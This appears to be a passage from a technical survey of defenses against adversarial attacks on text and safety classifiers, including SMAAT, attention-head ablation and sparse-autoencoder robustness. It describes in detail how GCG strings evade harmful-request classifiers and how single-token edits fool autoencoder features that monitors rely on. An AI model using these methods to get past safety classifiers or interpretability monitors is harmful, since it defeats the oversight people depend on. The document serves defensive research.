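Oddly, training without the original reviews worked best. When every training review opens with three words unrelated to its label, a classifier can do well by ignoring the opening. Testing with the trigger at the end of the review would show whether the classifier had learned more than that, but Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report such a test. The labels are also doubtful, since the search tends to find words of praise such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating". Training on those may teach the classifier to discount praise that a reader would take seriously.

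### Adversarial training against GCG

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) makes BERT-type classifiers more robust without generating any attack text. These classifiers condense a text into a single vector just before the final layer. The paper's method, SMAAT, uses PGD to shift that vector to raise the loss, then trains the final layer to classify the shifted vector correctly. The gradient passes through only one layer, so training takes about a quarter to a third of the GPU time of ordinary adversarial training.

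They chose the last layer because that is where the vectors of attacked texts lie furthest from those of ordinary texts. The pattern is reversed in image classifiers and in models like Llama, where training only the last layer gave results similar to standard training.

After the repair, a BERT classifier's average accuracy under three word-swapping attacks rose from 8.7% to 67.4% on movie reviews and from 34.2% to 73.5% on news articles. Accuracy on unaltered text did not fall by more than 0.5 points on any of the three datasets. The earlier layers stayed frozen in these experiments, so the repair could not have reduced superposition inside the model the way adversarial training did in toy networks.

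They also applied SMAAT to classifiers that flag harmful requests, and tested the classifiers with GCG. The attack added 20 tokens to each request and ran for 50 rounds, with 100 candidate strings per round. They made a new string for every request and every classifier, including the retrained ones. The table gives percentages before and after SMAAT.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy on unaltered requests | Attacked harmful requests still flagged |
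|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, BERT | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| AdvBench, RoBERTa | 100 → 100 | 0 → 99.2 |
| AdvBench, DistilBERT | 99.6 → 99.2 | 0 → 97.5 |
| HH-RLHF, BERT | 95.4 → 95.4 | 26.4 → 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF, RoBERTa | 94.8 → 94.8 | 0.3 → 96.8 |
| HH-RLHF, DistilBERT | 98.7 → 98.5 | 6.5 → 39.5 |

The repair barely reduces performance on unaltered requests, but its benefit varies widely. AdvBench has only 240 test requests, and the nearly perfect scores before the attack suggest that its harmful and safe requests are easy to tell apart. On HH-RLHF, which is much larger, two of the three classifiers still missed about half or more of the attacked requests.

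Fifty rounds is also a fairly short search, and Howe and colleagues found that GCG succeeds more often as the attacker uses more computation. A retrained classifier can resist a gradient search because its loss has become too flat for the search to follow, yet remain vulnerable to other attacks. One way to check this would be to try the strings made for the original classifiers on the retrained ones.

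Even if the protection holds, the developer has learned nothing about what the strings exploited. Anyone who trained a new classifier on the same data would have to repeat the procedure.

### Switching off attention heads

A defender can also look for the part of a model that an attack acts on, without working out what the attack exploits. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) did this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of toxic comments. They trained each model on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

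They attacked the classifiers by changing the embeddings with PGD, then replacing the changed embeddings with real tokens. They then switched off each of a classifier's 144 attention heads in turn and measured how the loss changed on the texts that had fooled it. If the loss fell, that head had contributed to the error. Switching off one head raised the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments by 70.4 points, from near zero.

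They then switched off the two worst heads in each classifier and compared the result with two kinds of retraining. One was adversarial training with single gradient steps, for which they report the best of ten passes through the data. The other added attacked texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on attacked text.

| Classifier | No repair | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked texts added |
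|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

The heads seem to detect toxicity, so switching them off can make a classifier much worse. On a test set that was 90% toxic, the RoBERTa classifier's score fell by 36.9 points. Switching off heads looks best on Jigsaw, where the score on ordinary comments falls by less than one point, but only 7.9% of those comments are toxic.

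The mix of comments probably explains much of the gain too. The attacks on Jigsaw started from 583 toxic comments and 6,817 harmless ones, and they fooled BERT 5,026 times. At least 4,443 of those successes, or 88%, must be harmless comments that BERT labelled toxic. A program that labelled every comment harmless would be right on all of these, and on 92.1% of the unaltered comments. For RoBERTa, it would be right on at least 76% of the successful attacks. The repair's 66.0% and 73.1% are both lower. The gains are also much smaller on ToxiGen, where about half of the original statements are toxic.

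Furniturewala and Zubiaga used half of the attacked texts to find the heads and got nearly the same gain on the other half. But both halves came from attacks on the original classifiers, and the researchers don't report a new attack on a classifier with those heads switched off. An attacker who knew about the repair could run the same search again and might find strings that work through other heads.

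They also tested Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier, on ToxiGen. Switching off one head recovered 37.3 points under attack, but they did not measure whether this hurt performance on ordinary text.

### Changing the features with one token

A repair based on a feature needs an accurate description of that feature. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily an attacker could change which features are active by changing or adding one token. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. To get features for the whole text, they appended "The previous sentence is about" and read the features at the last token.

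Their untargeted attacks move the features away from those of the original text, while their targeted attacks move them towards those of a chosen, unrelated text. Either kind can apply to all the active features or just one.

GCG needs a loss that changes smoothly, but a feature is either in the active set or not. Li and colleagues therefore took gradients from the feature values before the autoencoder sets most of them to zero, then tested the candidate tokens on the measure they cared about, such as the share of active features two texts have in common. These are three of their successful attacks on whole sets of features.

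| Original text | Altered text | Aim | Overlap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" | Lose the original features | 100%, then 23.8% |
| "Federated sales decline in August" | "Federated defenses decline in August" | Match "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" | 27.1%, then 61.3% |
| "a subtle and well-crafted (for the most part) chiller" | "a subtle and well-crafted atividade for the most part) chiller" | Match "and the lesson, in the end, is nothing new" | 29.2%, then 67.3% |

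In the main experiment, one token typically reduced the overlap with the original features to between 20% and 30%, or nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text, averaged over attacks on every position in the text. When Li and colleagues targeted single features, they could switch more than 60% of them, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active to begin with, probably because no input activates those features.

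A feature could be attacked even when its description was clear. For example, one feature responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Changing "several" to "Mesozoic" earlier in a sentence switched this feature off at "hurled", although that word was still there.

Ordinary rewording had less effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%. None of the individual features selected for the test switched on or off.

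Li and colleagues argue that the attacks mainly disturb the autoencoder, not the language model. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers on the language model's activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline is about business. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. But a headline can still be about business after its details have changed. Changing one word of a five-word headline changes a fifth of the text. "Federated defenses decline in August" is no longer about sales, and "defenses" could belong in a sports report, so some of the headline's features should change.

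The results are more worrying for monitoring than for analysing ordinary text, because if an opponent chooses the words, an inactive feature is poor evidence that the text lacks the matching content.

An active feature doesn't necessarily cause the model's answer, because an autoencoder normally runs alongside the model and its output doesn't affect that answer. To show that a feature matters, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes. But the classifiers that Bricken and Dugan and their colleagues built take the features as input, so switching off a feature can change their answer directly. Li and colleagues don't see their findings as a reason to reject autoencoders, and suggest using the attacks to filter out unreliable features.

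### A guarantee, and what it covers

A search can show that a feature changes, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits that hold for every point in a region. They study interpretable replacement networks, which include sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers using a small number of active features. In both cases, the features can explain the model only where the replacement closely matches it.

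Their definition takes a region of possible activations and a number δ. The replacement is δ-equivalent to the model if, at every point *h* in the region,

| model(*h*) − replacement(*h*) | ≤ δ in every coordinate

An autoencoder is supposed to return its input, so model(*h*) is *h*. Suppose *h* is a single number between 1 and 2, and the autoencoder returns 0.9*h* + 0.05. The error is 0.1*h* − 0.05, which rises from 0.05 at *h* = 1 to 0.15 at *h* = 2. The autoencoder's largest error on this region is 0.15, so it is 0.15-equivalent there. Testing only *h* = 1 would underestimate the largest error by a factor of three.

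The main theorem is about a program that checks such bounds on a box, a region in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. If the program accepts δ, the error is at most δ everywhere in the box, including at untested points. The program guarantees this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. For example, if one activation lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Ladner and Althoff used the proof checker Lean to check the steps they added to existing methods.

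The theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will accept every replacement that is accurate enough, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones.

To build the boxes, they paraphrased sentences, recorded the activations at one word that stayed the same, and took the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. If two paraphrases give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. The guarantee covers only activations inside the box, so it might not apply to a paraphrase they hadn't tried.

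The same gap affects their demonstrations of fragility. They used PGD to search the boxes for the points where the 20 most active features changed most. For Gemma 2's autoencoders, the average overlap corresponds to keeping about 17 of the 20 features when the box came from swapping one synonym, and 14 when it came from full rewording. For GPT-2's, it corresponds to keeping about 11 and 5. In their opening example, the new features for the word "culture" come from a point that PGD found in the box, not from the rewritten sentence, though the example seems to show a synonym changing them.

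On GPT-2, the proven bounds were generally larger in later layers. PGD also found larger errors there, so the loose calculation alone cannot explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one autoencoder to keep its errors small across whole boxes. This reduced the bound by about 90%, and the average number of features active on ordinary text fell from 74.4 to 13.9, but the autoencoder reconstructed ordinary activations slightly less accurately.

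Even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed after 21% of the paraphrases that swapped one word for a synonym. If the model's computation changes, a faithful account of it should change too. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that a replacement is faithful, since a useless one that always showed the same features would also be stable.

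The theorem also doesn't test the descriptions, so a replacement could match the model's numbers exactly even if one of its features is described wrongly. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement may be incomplete, with no feature for something important.

### Using an attack to test a description

An incomplete description of a feature can still be useful. From the description "responds to 'nobody' in the hypothesis", we can predict that a new hypothesis containing "nobody" will activate the feature, and the feature's weights let us predict which way the classifier's answer will move. We can test both predictions by writing such a hypothesis, even if the feature also responds to other things.

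| Does the new text activate the feature? | Classifier is wrong on it but right on a matched text | Classifier is right on both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Supports the description and the predicted effect | Supports the description, but the effect is too weak or something else outweighs it |
| No | The attack works, but for some other reason | The description may be wrong, or the feature may miss some texts that fit it |

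The top-left result is the most useful to a defender. The evidence that the feature causes the error is much stronger if setting the feature to zero also corrects the error, because the added word affects other parts of the model too.

The bottom-right result is ambiguous because some features respond unreliably. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

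People compared 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature with the originals and judged 79% of them indistinguishable in content, compared with 83% for real activating passages, so differences in content don't explain the failures. In early trials, adding a written description to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some descriptions were too general, which would also be a problem for anyone using them to write an attack.

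One text that fails to activate a feature is weak evidence against the feature's description. If a feature responds to half of the texts that fit its description, a single text will fail half the time, but five independent texts will all fail only about 3% of the time.

A description's failures sometimes lead to a better one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Other researchers had taken such features to represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases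 of reasoning that did not. None of the features met the paper's criteria for representing reasoning.

They suggest that autoencoders favour simple cues because training penalises every active feature. Suppose reasoning always comes with a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", while the rest of its signal is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. A penalty that shrinks every value by 0.2 leaves the cue at 0.8 and sets about 95 of the other 100 values to zero. The strong feature that remains correlates with reasoning in the data, but it detects the word "wait". For an attacker or a defender, "wait" is a more useful description than "reasoning", because they can add the word to a text or remove it.

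The fragility that Li and colleagues found is less of a problem for these tests than for monitoring. They had to search for tokens that switched single features, and synonyms never switched them. Writing a natural sentence is closer to choosing synonyms than to running that search. A string found by gradient search doesn't test a description, because nobody predicted anything about the string beforehand.

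The same kind of test can check a repair. After balancing "nobody" and retraining, a developer can write new sentences with the word and see whether the classifier still gets them wrong. If it gets them right, the developer can run a new gradient search on the retrained classifier to look for weaknesses that haven't been described yet.
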